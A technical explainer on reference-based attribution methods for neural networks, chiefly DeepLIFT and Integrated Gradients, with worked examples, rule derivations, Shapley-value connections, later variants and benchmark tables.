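# Reference-based attribution (DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients) and its use during training

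## Credit, gradients and the need for a reference

Reference-based attribution explains why a neural network gave a particular output. It compares the output on the input of interest with the output on a second input, the reference, which the user picks to represent the absence of anything interesting, such as a black image for a network that recognises objects. It then divides the difference between the two outputs among the parts of the input, so that each pixel, word or measurement gets a share of the credit. The two best-known methods are DeepLIFT, presented in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), and Integrated Gradients, presented in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017). Early applications included DNA sequences, retinal photographs and machine translation, and in all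 of them researchers computed attributions only after the network had been trained. Other researchers have since used related calculations during training, where the attributions help to decide what the network learns.

A neural network is a formula built from smaller ones called units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from earlier units by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Units are arranged in layers. The first layer takes in the input, and the last produces the output, such as a score for "cat".

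The gradient of that output is a list of slopes, one per input number. Each slope is the rate at which the output would change if that number moved by a tiny amount and the others stayed fixed. Backpropagation computes all the slopes in a single sweep from the output back to the input. It multiplies the weights and the slopes of the functions along each chain of units, then adds up the products of all the chains that connect an input to the output. Training uses the same sweep to compute the slopes of the loss, a number that measures the network's error, with respect to the weights. It then shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

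Sundararajan and colleagues define attribution for a function F that represents the network and maps n input numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ) to a value between 0 and 1. An attribution of the prediction F(x) relative to a reference input x′ is a list of n numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to F(x). The definition doesn't specify how to compute the aᵢ, and the methods differ in how they do it.

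In one application, they trained a network to sort questions by the type of answer each one calls for. The attributions gave credit to "how many" when the network predicted a number, much as a hand-written rule would. But in a question that began "did charles oakley play more minutes", the attributions also gave credit to "charles" when the network correctly predicted a yes-or-no answer. The list of attributions showed that a correct prediction was based partly on an accident of the training data.

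### Two failures of the plain gradient

Since backpropagation delivers the gradient almost for free, it is the obvious first candidate for the aᵢ. What it lacks shows up even in a linear model. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, imagine a formula for an investor's capital in ten years, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts in two investments. The gradient is (1.05, 10), and it is the right guide to where the next dollar should go. Now suppose that the investor has 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second. Of the final 115,000 dollars, the first investment accounts for 105,000 and the second for 10,000, which is the opposite ranking. To get these figures one multiplies each slope by the amount invested. The same recipe for a network goes by the name gradient × input:

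aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ

For a weighted sum like this one, gradient × input divides the output exactly among the inputs. Neural networks are nonlinear, though, and nonlinearity can make the attributions wrong in two ways.

Gradients can miss an input's contribution when the output has saturated, meaning that small changes to the input no longer affect it. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input and one ReLU, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the output is still 1, and only x could have raised it from 0. Yet the slope there is 0, so the gradient gives x no credit. Multiplying the gradient by the input does not help, because 2 × 0 is still 0. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, saturation causes gradients to single out irrelevant features in image networks.

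Saturation is also a problem for methods that remove one input at a time and measure the change in output, as Shrikumar and colleagues show. Their example has two inputs and in effect computes y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂). When i₁ = i₂ = 1, the output is 1. Setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1, because the other input is enough by itself. Removing one input at a time therefore assigns no importance to either, although removing both reduces the output to 0.

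The other failure comes from thresholds. Shrikumar and colleagues take one ReLU with a bias of −10, so that the output is ReLU(x − 10). Nothing happens until x passes 10, and then the output rises from zero, smoothly and slowly. The gradient behaves quite differently. It is 0 below the threshold and 1 above it, with nothing in between, and gradient × input jumps with it:

| x | Output | Gradient | Gradient × input | Change in output since x = 0 |
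|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 10.01 | 0.01 |
| 12 | 2 | 1 | 12 | 2 |

Between the first two rows, x changes by 0.02 and the output by 0.01, but the credit for x jumps from 0 to more than 10. With the bias's score of −10 included, the scores still add up to the correct output, 10.01 − 10 = 0.01. But usually only the inputs' scores are shown, and a reader who sees only those would conclude that x had suddenly become very important. The last column of the table compares the output with its value at another input, so it has no such jump and would also have captured the rise in the saturation example.

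### Blame implies a comparison

Sundararajan and colleagues point out that when people blame something on a cause, they implicitly compare it with what would happen without that cause. Someone who blames a late arrival on the snow is comparing the journey with the same journey without snow. A network has no built-in equivalent of absence, because every pixel has some value, and black is a value like any other. Someone therefore has to choose the reference x′ in the definition of the attribution problem. The quantity to divide among the inputs is then F(x) − F(x′). In the saturation example, with 0 as the reference, this difference is 1, and x gets all of it because only x has changed.

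Attribution explains a prediction relative to a reference, so the correct credits for the same model and prediction can change with the reference. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of a model that multiplies its two inputs, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, at the point (1, 1), where the output is 1. Compared with (0, 0), both inputs have risen, but raising either one alone would leave the output at 0, and Integrated Gradients gives each a credit of ½. Compared with (1, 0), only x₂ has changed, and it gets the full credit of 1. Choosing a sensible reference for a real image or sentence is harder, but the choice seems difficult to avoid.

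Some methods use a reference without stating it. Gradient × input has no explicit reference, but xᵢ equals xᵢ − 0, so the formula implicitly uses a reference of all zeros, as Shrikumar and colleagues point out. As a result, in an image where 0 means black, a black pixel always gets zero credit, even if the network depends on that pixel being dark. Sarpong and Commey extend the observation to all methods that split an output into a sum of contributions, which they say need a reference point whether or not it is stated. The gradient alone has no reference, which Shrikumar and colleagues consider a limitation because the gradient describes the output only in the immediate neighbourhood of one input.

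Gradient × input fails on both examples, even though it already compares with zero, because it takes the slope at one end of the step and applies it to the whole step. From 0 to 2, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has slope 1 for the first half and slope 0 for the second, and gradient × input uses only the second slope. The average slope is ½, and ½ × 2 gives the correct credit of 1. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients are two ways to find such an average in a network with many inputs and layers. DeepLIFT passes finite differences back from unit to unit, and Integrated Gradients adds up gradients at many points between the reference and the input.

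*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) describes attribution patching, which estimates how a language model's output would change if one internal activation took the value it has on a different prompt. In the paper's tests, the second prompt is the first with two people's names swapped. The estimate is the gradient multiplied by the difference between the two activations. The reference is therefore explicit, and much more meaningful than zero. But the gradient is still taken at a single point, so even with a well-chosen reference the estimate can be wrong if the gradient changes between the two activations. *RelP* reports that the estimates become noisy and less reliable in deep, strongly nonlinear networks.

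*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an earlier, related method to DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, for image classifiers. LRP starts at the output, whose relevance is the output score, and works back one layer at a time. Each unit passes its relevance to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each of them added to its sum (activation times weight). If a unit has relevance 8 and its two inputs added 3 and 1, they receive 6 and 2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, except for what the biases absorb, which *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) explains.

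The LRP rule doesn't mention a reference input, but Ancona and colleagues proved that in a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, the most common version of LRP gives the same scores as gradient × input, ignoring a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. It therefore has the same hidden reference of zero and the same trouble with thresholds. At x = 10.01 in the table, x adds 10.01 to a sum of 0.01, so its relevance is (10.01 / 0.01) × 0.01, which is again 10.01. LRP is still in use. *RelP* replaces the gradient in attribution patching with coefficients from LRP, using rules adapted to the parts of a language model, and *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) traces LRP's spread from image networks to recurrent networks, transformers and state space models. Dividing a fixed total as it flows backwards through a network is also useful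 for purposes other than explanation.

### Explaining a finished model and steering an unfinished one

All of these methods were first used post hoc, to inspect a trained model without changing it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines post hoc methods as attempts to compute attributions from an already trained model without modifying its training. An online signal, by contrast, is a quantity that the training procedure computes repeatedly while the model is learning and that changes how the model learns.

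Some methods use attribution scores to guide training but compute them beforehand. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) describes a common recipe for small language models: train a model, compute its Integrated Gradients scores on the training data, then train again with those scores as guidance. The scores come from the finished first model and stay fixed while the second one trains, so any biases in the first model can pass into the second.

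Errors in attribution matter more when the attributions feed back into a model. A person looking at a misleading heat map may have other evidence. *Playing the Network Backward* observes that as attribution moves from inspecting models to improving and controlling them, its known defects can cause failures in any procedure that relies on it. If a training procedure used gradient × input to find useless inputs, an input whose effect had saturated would look useless even though it had contributed to the output.

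An attribution signal computed during training can act on four things, including the loss and the set of units in the network. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) summarises methods that change the loss to push a model's attributions towards the regions of the input that people have marked as the proper evidence. *The Growth Path Is the Missing Half of Neural Networks* (Jin and Li, 2026) uses attribution to choose the units. Every 100 training updates, its method distributes a fixed amount of credit from the outputs back through the layers, then splits units whose credit stays high and removes those whose credit runs low. The credit rule resembles LRP in form and has no explicit reference. It multiplies a unit's average activation by the absolute size of its outgoing weights, which amounts to using zero activation as the reference.

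This kind of signal can also control changes to individual weights. A training procedure might track how much each weight's changes have lowered the loss in total on one task, then keep the weights with large totals close to their current values while the network learns the next task. The fourth target is the reward in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. If a game gives a score only after the last move, the procedure can assign parts of that score to the earlier moves that contributed to it.

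Many papers on attribution, including that of Sundararajan and colleagues, call the reference a "baseline", a word that has a different meaning in reinforcement learning. There, a baseline is usually an estimate of the reward to expect in a given situation, which the algorithm subtracts from the reward it received so that its updates fluctuate less. Both kinds of baseline are subtracted, but the one in reinforcement learning is a predicted score rather than an alternative input, and subtracting it does not by itself divide credit among features.

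## How DeepLIFT passes differences back through a network

DeepLIFT runs a network forwards twice and backwards once. The calculation has five steps:

1. Run the reference input through the network and record the activation of every unit.
2. Run the input of interest through the same network and record the activations again.
3. Subtract the first set of activations from the second. The result for each unit is its difference-from-reference, written Δ.
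4. For every unit, compute a multiplier for each of its immediate inputs.
5. Combine the multipliers from the output back to the input, then multiply each input's combined multiplier by its own Δ. The product is that input's contribution.

The user supplies only the reference input, because step 1 then fixes the reference activation of every hidden unit.

Let t be the output to explain, and let x₁, …, xₙ be the units of some layer that together determine t. Shrikumar and colleagues require the contributions of these units to add up to the change in the output:

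C(x₁, t) + … + C(xₙ, t) = Δt

They call this property summation-to-delta, though most of the literature calls it completeness. The multiplier is the contribution per unit of difference:

m(x, t) = C(x, t) / Δx

It resembles a derivative, except that it describes the whole step from the reference to the actual value instead of an infinitesimal one. Multipliers also combine as derivatives do. If the units xᵢ feed the units yⱼ, and these feed z, then

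m(xᵢ, z) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ, yⱼ) · m(yⱼ, z)

Under this chain rule, if the contributions of the xᵢ sum to each Δyⱼ, and those of the yⱼ sum to Δz, then the contributions of the xᵢ also sum to Δz. The rule has the same form as the one used in backpropagation, so a single backward pass gives the contributions of all the inputs. The pass also scores the hidden units, which can help in deciding which to prune.

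### The Linear and Rescale rules

What remains is to find the multipliers within a single unit, first for its weighted sum and then for its function.

The bias b in y = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ is the same in both runs, so it cancels in the subtraction, leaving Δy = Σ wᵢΔxᵢ. The Linear rule uses the weight wᵢ as the multiplier. DeepLIFT therefore never assigns credit to biases, whereas gradient × input can.

The function that follows has only one input, so that input must get all of Δy. The Rescale rule therefore sets the multiplier to Δy/Δx. When Δx is close to zero, this division is numerically unstable, so the rule uses the ordinary derivative instead.

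These two rules fix both failures of the gradient. Take the unit ReLU(x − 10) at x = 12 with a reference of 0. The sum inside the unit rises from −10 to 2, a difference of 12, and the output rises from 0 to 2. The multiplier is 2/12, so x gets a credit of 12 × 2/12 = 2, which equals the change in output. Just above the threshold, at x = 10.01, the credit is 0.01.

In the saturation example, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂), both inputs go from 0 to 1. The sum inside the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0, so the ReLU's multiplier is (−1)/(−2) = ½. The weights before and after the ReLU are both −1. Each input's combined multiplier is therefore (−1) × ½ × (−1) = ½, and each input gets half the credit for the rise in y from 0 to 1.

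### Opposing inputs and the Shapley value

The Rescale rule runs into trouble when inputs cancel each other inside a unit. Shrikumar and colleagues use a small network that computes the smaller of two numbers:

min(i₁, i₂) = i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂)

Suppose that the input is (1, 3) and the reference is (0, 0). The output rises from 0 to 1. The sum inside the ReLU goes from 0 to −2, but the ReLU outputs 0 both times, so its Rescale multiplier is 0 and it passes no contribution back. The only other path to the output is the direct one from i₁, so Rescale gives contributions of (1, 0). Yet if i₂ had stayed at 0, the output would have stayed at 0 too. Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient methods also give (1, 0) here, because the slope with respect to the larger input is zero.

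A rule called RevealCancel treats the upward and downward pushes on a unit separately. It splits Δx into a positive part Δx⁺ and a negative part Δx⁻, and measures what each part does to the unit's output both before and after the other part has arrived. With x⁰ as the reference value and f as the unit's function, the positive part gets

Δy⁺ = ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰)] + ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁻ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁻)]

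The formula for Δy⁻ is the same with the signs exchanged. Dividing Δy⁺ by Δx⁺ and Δy⁻ by Δx⁻ gives two multipliers instead of one. In the min network, i₁ pushes the ReLU's sum up by 1 and i₂ pushes it down by 3:

| Order of arrival | Effect of the +1 from i₁ | Effect of the −3 from i₂ |
|---|---|---|
| i₁ first | ReLU(1) − ReLU(0) = 1 | ReLU(−2) − ReLU(1) = −1 |
| i₂ first | ReLU(−2) − ReLU(−3) = 0 | ReLU(−3) − ReLU(0) = 0 |
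| Average | ½ | −½ |

The network subtracts the ReLU's output from i₁, so RevealCancel gives i₁ a contribution of 1 − ½ = ½ and i₂ a contribution of 0 − (−½) = ½.

Averaging over orders in this way comes from game theory. Start with every input at its reference value, switch the inputs to their actual values one at a time, and note how much the output changes at each switch. An input's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. As a formula, for n inputs,

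φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the rest have their reference values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. For min at (1, 3), switching either input alone to its actual value changes nothing, and then switching the other raises the output by 1, so the Shapley values are also (0.5, 0.5).

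*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties: the scores add up to the output, an absent input gets zero, and an input's score does not fall if the model changes so that the input adds at least as much as before in every context. Computing them exactly is impractical for an image with hundreds of pixels, because the sum for each input covers 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets. RevealCancel computes exact Shapley values only for the two groups of pushes at each unit, then passes them back linearly. Its scores match the Shapley values in the min example, but not in every network.

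Rescale is sometimes a better choice than RevealCancel. The ReLU in the earlier example outputs zero until its input reaches 10. If one group of inputs raises the total by 12 and another lowers it by 5, the total is 7 and the output stays at zero. Rescale gives both groups a score of zero. RevealCancel gives them +1 and −1, because the first group alone would have taken the total 2 above the threshold. If activity below the threshold is only noise, these two scores are noise as well, and Shrikumar and colleagues recommend Rescale in such cases.

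### Stopping before the final squeeze

Classifiers usually end with a function that turns scores into probabilities. A sigmoid maps one score to a value between 0 and 1, and a softmax turns a list of class scores into probabilities that add up to 1. DeepLIFT computes contributions to the score before this last step because of completeness.

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), the first DeepLIFT preprint, gives the clearest version of their example. The output is the sigmoid of x₁ + x₂, and the reference is (0, 0), where the sigmoid equals 0.5. If x₁ = 100 and x₂ = 0, the output is almost 1, and x₁ gets the whole difference of 0.5. If both are 100, the output is still almost 1 (the 2017 paper misprints it as close to 0), and each input gets 0.25. The credit for x₁ has halved although x₁ is still 100. Its contribution to the sum x₁ + x₂ is 100 in both cases.

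With a softmax, stopping early would give an input credit for raising every class score equally, even though this has no effect on the probabilities. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore subtract the input's average contribution across all classes from its contribution to each class.

### The original experiments

For their first test, in 2017, Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to 99.2% test accuracy on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They then used attributions to turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3 or a 6. For each pixel, they subtracted its score for the target digit from its score for the original digit. They erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 pixels, or 20% of the image. They measured success by how far the network's log-odds moved from the original digit towards the target, over 1,000 images.

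RevealCancel moved the log-odds further than the other backpropagation-based methods, and replacing it with Rescale in various layers made the result worse. Integrated Gradients, with either 5 or 10 steps, did about as well as gradient × input. The researchers concluded that saturation and thresholds rarely matter on MNIST. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that DeepLIFT solves those two problems, but better evidence that separating positive from negative contributions helps. In a smaller repeat on 20 images, Lundberg and Lee found that the 2017 version of DeepLIFT beat the older version, which had no RevealCancel rule.

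The second test used simulated DNA, so that the researchers knew which letters mattered. Proteins that regulate genes attach to short patterns in DNA called motifs. The researchers generated random sequences of 200 letters and inserted motifs for two such proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. A quarter of the sequences had both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1, and a quarter neither. One network learned to answer three yes-or-no questions about each sequence: whether it contained GATA1, whether it contained TAL1, and whether it contained both. A good attribution method should give the TAL1 motif a high score for the TAL1 question, a low one for the GATA1 question, and a high one for the question about both.

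The third question resembles the min example because its answer depends on the weaker of two signals. On this question, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with Rescale sometimes gave a strong TAL1 motif a score of zero or less. Using RevealCancel in the network's last layer corrected this. Gradient × input also showed the threshold problem. Its scores jumped once a motif match reached a certain strength, then differed little between good and excellent matches. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward sweep, gave TAL1 credit for the GATA1 question.

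The cleanest scores came from using Rescale in the early layers, whose units act as motif detectors and are often inactive, and RevealCancel in the last layer. On MNIST, using RevealCancel throughout had worked better. DeepLIFT users therefore have to choose a rule for each layer as well as a reference, and two reasonable choices can give different explanations. DeepLIFT is still used in genomics. *Multiscale footprints reveal the organization of cis-regulatory elements* used it to score each base pair in a DNA sequence, with 20 shuffled sequences as references.

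### DeepLIFT as a modified gradient

Ancona and colleagues proved that DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule is a form of backpropagation with one substitution. Wherever the ordinary sweep would multiply by the slope f′(z) of a unit's function, DeepLIFT multiplies by the average slope between the reference value z⁰ and the actual value z:

g(z) = (f(z) − f(z⁰)) / (z − z⁰)

The result for each input is then multiplied by xᵢ − xᵢ⁰. This works because the chain rule for multipliers has the same form as the chain rule for slopes, and the Linear rule already uses the ordinary slope of a weighted sum. DeepLIFT's backward pass therefore differs from ordinary backpropagation only at the activation functions, so a programmer can implement the method by overriding only their gradients.

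The formula also shows that DeepLIFT approximates Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients averages the slope of the entire network, whereas DeepLIFT averages the slope of each unit separately and multiplies the averages. The product of these averages generally differs from the average of the products, so DeepLIFT can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function. In tests on image and text networks, Ancona and colleagues found that the two methods usually agreed closely and that DeepLIFT was faster.

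They did not agree on a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that multiplies signals by gates to control what it remembers. The three rules of 2017 do not cover multiplication, so Ancona and colleagues left the gradient of multiplication unmodified, and completeness failed. Suppose two factors both rise from 0 to 1. At the end point, the slope of their product with respect to each factor is 1, so each factor gets a credit of 1. The credits total 2, but the product rises by only 1.

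The 2016 preprint, *Not Just A Black Box*, did contain a rule for products. For y = ab, the multiplier is b⁰ + ½Δb for a and a⁰ + ½Δa for b. In the example, each factor then gets a contribution of ½, and the two add up to the correct total.

### DeepSHAP

Lundberg and Lee adapted DeepLIFT to approximate Shapley values quickly. Their method, DeepSHAP, computes exact Shapley values for small components of the network, such as a weighted sum or an activation function, and converts them into multipliers that the chain rule can combine. For a function with one input, the Shapley value is Δy, so this step reproduces the Rescale rule. The chain rule then introduces error because it treats the rest of the network as linear. According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), this makes DeepLIFT's estimates biased. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross developed a less biased alternative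 in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019). It sends probability distributions through the network instead of single activations, and requires many more model evaluations.

The gain over DeepLIFT is clearest for operations that pick the largest of several numbers. In the 2016 preprint, the largest number gets all the credit. Lundberg and Lee told 52 people a story about three men who earned $5 because the best of them answered five questions correctly, while the others answered four and none. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0, and people's own divisions of the money agreed with them much better than with DeepLIFT's. The result shows how people share credit, but not how a network works. In image networks, the largest value can also be in different positions for the reference and the input. The innsight package, described in Koenen and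 Wright's *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), therefore lets users treat a layer that picks the largest value as an average during the backward sweep.

The original DeepSHAP used the average input as its single reference. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components*, proved that the correct procedure is to compute attributions against many references separately and average the results. The difference can be large. For example, ReLU(x − 10) outputs 2 at x = 12, and it outputs 0 and 10 at the references 0 and 20. The average reference is 10, where the output is 0, so x gets a credit of +2. Against the two references separately, x gets +2 and −8, which average to −3. The −3 measures the output against the average output over the references, while the +2 measures it against the output for the average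 input, which may not resemble any real input.

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) extended the method to chains of different models. For example, a bank's loan model may take as input a credit score from another company's model. Each company can divide the attribution for its own model's output among that model's inputs, so the companies need not share their models. DeepSHAP was about ten times as fast as methods that treat the model as a black box and estimate Shapley values by sampling, and its explanations did as well in tests that hid features in order of importance.

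### New rules for a new architecture

Every new kind of operation needs its own rule, and a poor rule can account for much of the error. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) reports an example from relevance propagation, involving the softmax that transformers use to compute attention weights between words. On a sentiment dataset, the correlation between the attributions and the effect of removing one word at a time was only 0.22. Bypassing the softmax rule raised it to 0.52.

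Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, wrote DeepLIFT rules for VMamba, an image network that reads a picture as four sequences, each in a different scanning order. Along each sequence it carries a running state h, which it updates at step t by

hₜ = Āₜhₜ₋₁ + τₜBₜuₜ

The first term is what the network retains from earlier steps, and the second adds the new input uₜ. Āₜ, τₜ and Bₜ also depend on the picture, so the update multiplies several changing quantities. For products of two factors, MambaLIFT uses the same rule as the 2016 preprint. For the product of three, it gives each factor the change that factor causes alone, half of each change it causes jointly with one other factor, and a third of the change that needs all three. These shares are the Shapley values of the product, but not of the whole network.

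When the researchers kept only the part that each factor causes alone, the attributions added up to about −1% of the change in the class score instead of 100%, so interactions accounted for almost all of the change. Other ways of dividing the interactions preserved the total but ranked the pixels differently.

With the full rules, the contributions added up correctly to within two parts in 10¹⁵ at all 138 points the researchers checked in the smaller of two VMamba networks. But a faulty program can also produce correct totals. The researchers deliberately introduced four faults, and one of them, a wrong derivative for units whose Δ is zero, left the totals intact. They caught it by checking whether the multipliers approach the ordinary gradient for tiny differences.

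Kakati and Puhan tested the rankings by replacing the pixels of 1,000 images with the mean colour, once starting from the most relevant pixels and once from the least relevant. If a ranking is good, the class score falls early in the first case and late in the second. The table gives the difference between the areas under the two class-score curves, where higher is better. MambaLRP is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for the same family of networks.

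| Method | Smaller VMamba | Larger VMamba |
|---|---|---|
| MambaLIFT | 4.16 | 3.81 |
| MambaLRP | 3.88 | 3.72 |
| Integrated Gradients, same references | 2.54 | 2.68 |
| Random ranking | 0.01 | 0.01 |

MambaLIFT's small lead over MambaLRP depends on the test. When the researchers replaced pixels with a blurred copy instead, they could no longer show that MambaLIFT was better. Its lead over Integrated Gradients remained, but most of that lead seems to come from a rule taken from relevance propagation that gives extra weight to contributions pushing a unit in the direction it moved. On a separate set of images, replacing this rule with the plain Linear rule cut MambaLIFT's score from 4.10 to 2.79, not far above the 2.52 of Integrated Gradients.

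MambaLIFT was also slower than Integrated Gradients, partly because it used higher-precision arithmetic. On the smaller network, it took 2.17 seconds per image with one reference, while Integrated Gradients took 0.19 seconds with 30 steps.

Kakati and Puhan also reset parts of the network to their reference values and compared the effect on the class score with the credit MambaLIFT gave each part. Credit and effect had a correlation of 0.29 to 0.39 for the new input entering the state, depending on the reference, and a slightly negative correlation for the memory carried from earlier steps. With random-noise references, MambaLIFT gave memory 30% of the credit for the class score, yet preventing the network from carrying memory forward raised the score by 29% of the same total. Credit and effect agreed to within 0.14% for very small differences from the reference, so the mismatch arises when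 large changes interact.

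## How Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path

DeepLIFT needs a separate rule for each kind of operation in a network. Integrated Gradients needs only ordinary gradients, which any deep learning library can compute, but it needs them at many inputs instead of one. It moves from the reference x′ to the input x in a straight line, so that a photograph with a black reference gradually brightens to full strength, and it measures the gradient along the way. Sundararajan and colleagues define the attribution of input i as

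IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the reference to the input, blending the two in between. The expression inside the integral is the slope of the output with respect to input i at each blend, and integrating it from 0 to 1 gives the average slope over the line. The factor in front is input i's difference-from-reference, so each attribution is the average slope times that difference. In the saturation example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) with reference 0 and input 2, the average slope is ½ and the difference is 2, so the attribution is 1.

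Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Write g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) for the output as a function of progress along the line. By the chain rule, the slope of g is

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

By the theorem, the integral of a slope equals the total change, so integrating g′ from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0) = F(x) − F(x′). Integrating the right-hand side term by term gives IG₁ + … + IGₙ. The two results are equal, so the attributions add up to the difference between the two outputs. The proof requires F to be continuous and have a gradient almost everywhere. ReLU networks meet these conditions despite their kinks.

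### Replacing the integral with a sum

In practice, a program divides the line into m equal steps, computes the gradient at the end of each step, and averages the results:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1, …, m

With four steps, Integrated Gradients takes the gradient in the saturation example at x = 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. The slopes are 1, 0, 0 and 0, if the program uses the usual convention that a ReLU has slope 0 at its kink. Their average is ¼, and multiplying it by the change in x, which is 2, gives an attribution of 0.5, half the correct value. With 20 steps, nine of the points lie before the kink, and the attribution is 0.9. For any even number of steps m, the result is 1 − 2/m, so an even m must be at least 40 to come within 5% of the correct value. Taking the gradient at the middle of each step instead of the end gives exactly 1 with only four steps.

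Completeness makes such errors easy to spot. The user adds up the attributions and compares the total with F(x) − F(x′), which takes only two more runs of the network. In the four-step example, the total is 0.5 and the difference is 1, so the user should increase m. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend this check and report that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the approximation within 5%. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear. The check covers only the total, so it can miss errors that cancel, such as too much credit for one pixel and too little for another.

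### Other paths, and what they cost

The straight line is only one way to get from the reference to the input. Let γ(α) be any smooth path between them. The attribution along it is

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F(γ(α))/∂xᵢ · dγᵢ/dα dα

where dγᵢ/dα is the speed at which input i moves. The proof of completeness works for every such path, but the shares can differ. For the product x₁x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the straight line gives each input ½. A path that raises x₁ first gives x₁ nothing, because the product stays at 0 while x₂ is 0, and gives x₂ the full credit of 1.

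Most alternatives to the straight line aim to reduce noise. On photographs, Integrated Gradients often assigns credit to scattered background pixels. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) traced part of this noise to the straight line. The paper found that the gradient was about ten times as large as its component along the line, which is the only component that changes the output as the input moves along it. The other components should ideally cancel over the whole path, but gradients at different points tend to be similar, and much of the rest therefore accumulates.

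Their method, Guided IG, uses the gradients to choose the path. At each step it takes the pixels that have not yet reached their final values, finds the 10% with the smallest slopes, and moves only those. This avoids moving a pixel while its slope is steep. But each step depends on the gradient at the one before, so the steps for one image cannot run in parallel. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, measured 31.7 milliseconds per step for Guided IG and 1.6 for the standard method. Guided IG also does not guarantee linearity. If a network's output is the sum of two smaller networks' outputs, its attributions need not be the sum of theirs, because Guided IG chooses a separate path for each network.

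The evidence for Guided IG is mixed. In one of the 2021 tests, it scored 0.712 for locating the object in ImageNet photographs, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.655 and chance is 0.5. On retinal photographs, Guided IG scored 0.619 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.833. Forcing Guided IG's path to return to the straight line at 20 points raised its score to 0.863. In 2026, Myana and colleagues found that Guided IG's maps overlapped less with the objects than Integrated Gradients' maps did on all six ImageNet networks they tested.

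*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reduces noise by introducing large shapes before fine detail. It uses singular value decomposition to split the difference between the image and the reference, treated as a matrix, into a sum of simple patterns ordered by strength. The strongest pattern enters during the first 40% of the path, a pattern half as strong enters between 30% and 70%, and the faintest enters between 60% and 100%. The path does not depend on the model, so the method takes only about 16% longer than Integrated Gradients.

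The drawback of the spectral path is that pixels with identical roles and values can get different credit. Suppose the difference image contains a 2 × 2 block of ones and a single pixel of value one that shares no row or column with the block. The block is twice as strong a pattern as the single pixel. If the output is the product of the single pixel and one pixel from the block, the straight-line path gives each of the two pixels half the credit. On the spectral path, the single pixel arrives later and gets 97%.

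Kim and colleagues compared several methods by adding pixels to an image in order of attribution, then removing them in the same order. A good ranking raises the network's confidence early when pixels are added and lowers it early when they are removed. The table shows the difference between the two average confidences on ImageNet, and a higher value is better. Blur IG is an older method that starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it, so the user cannot choose the reference.

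| Method | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| Guided IG | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
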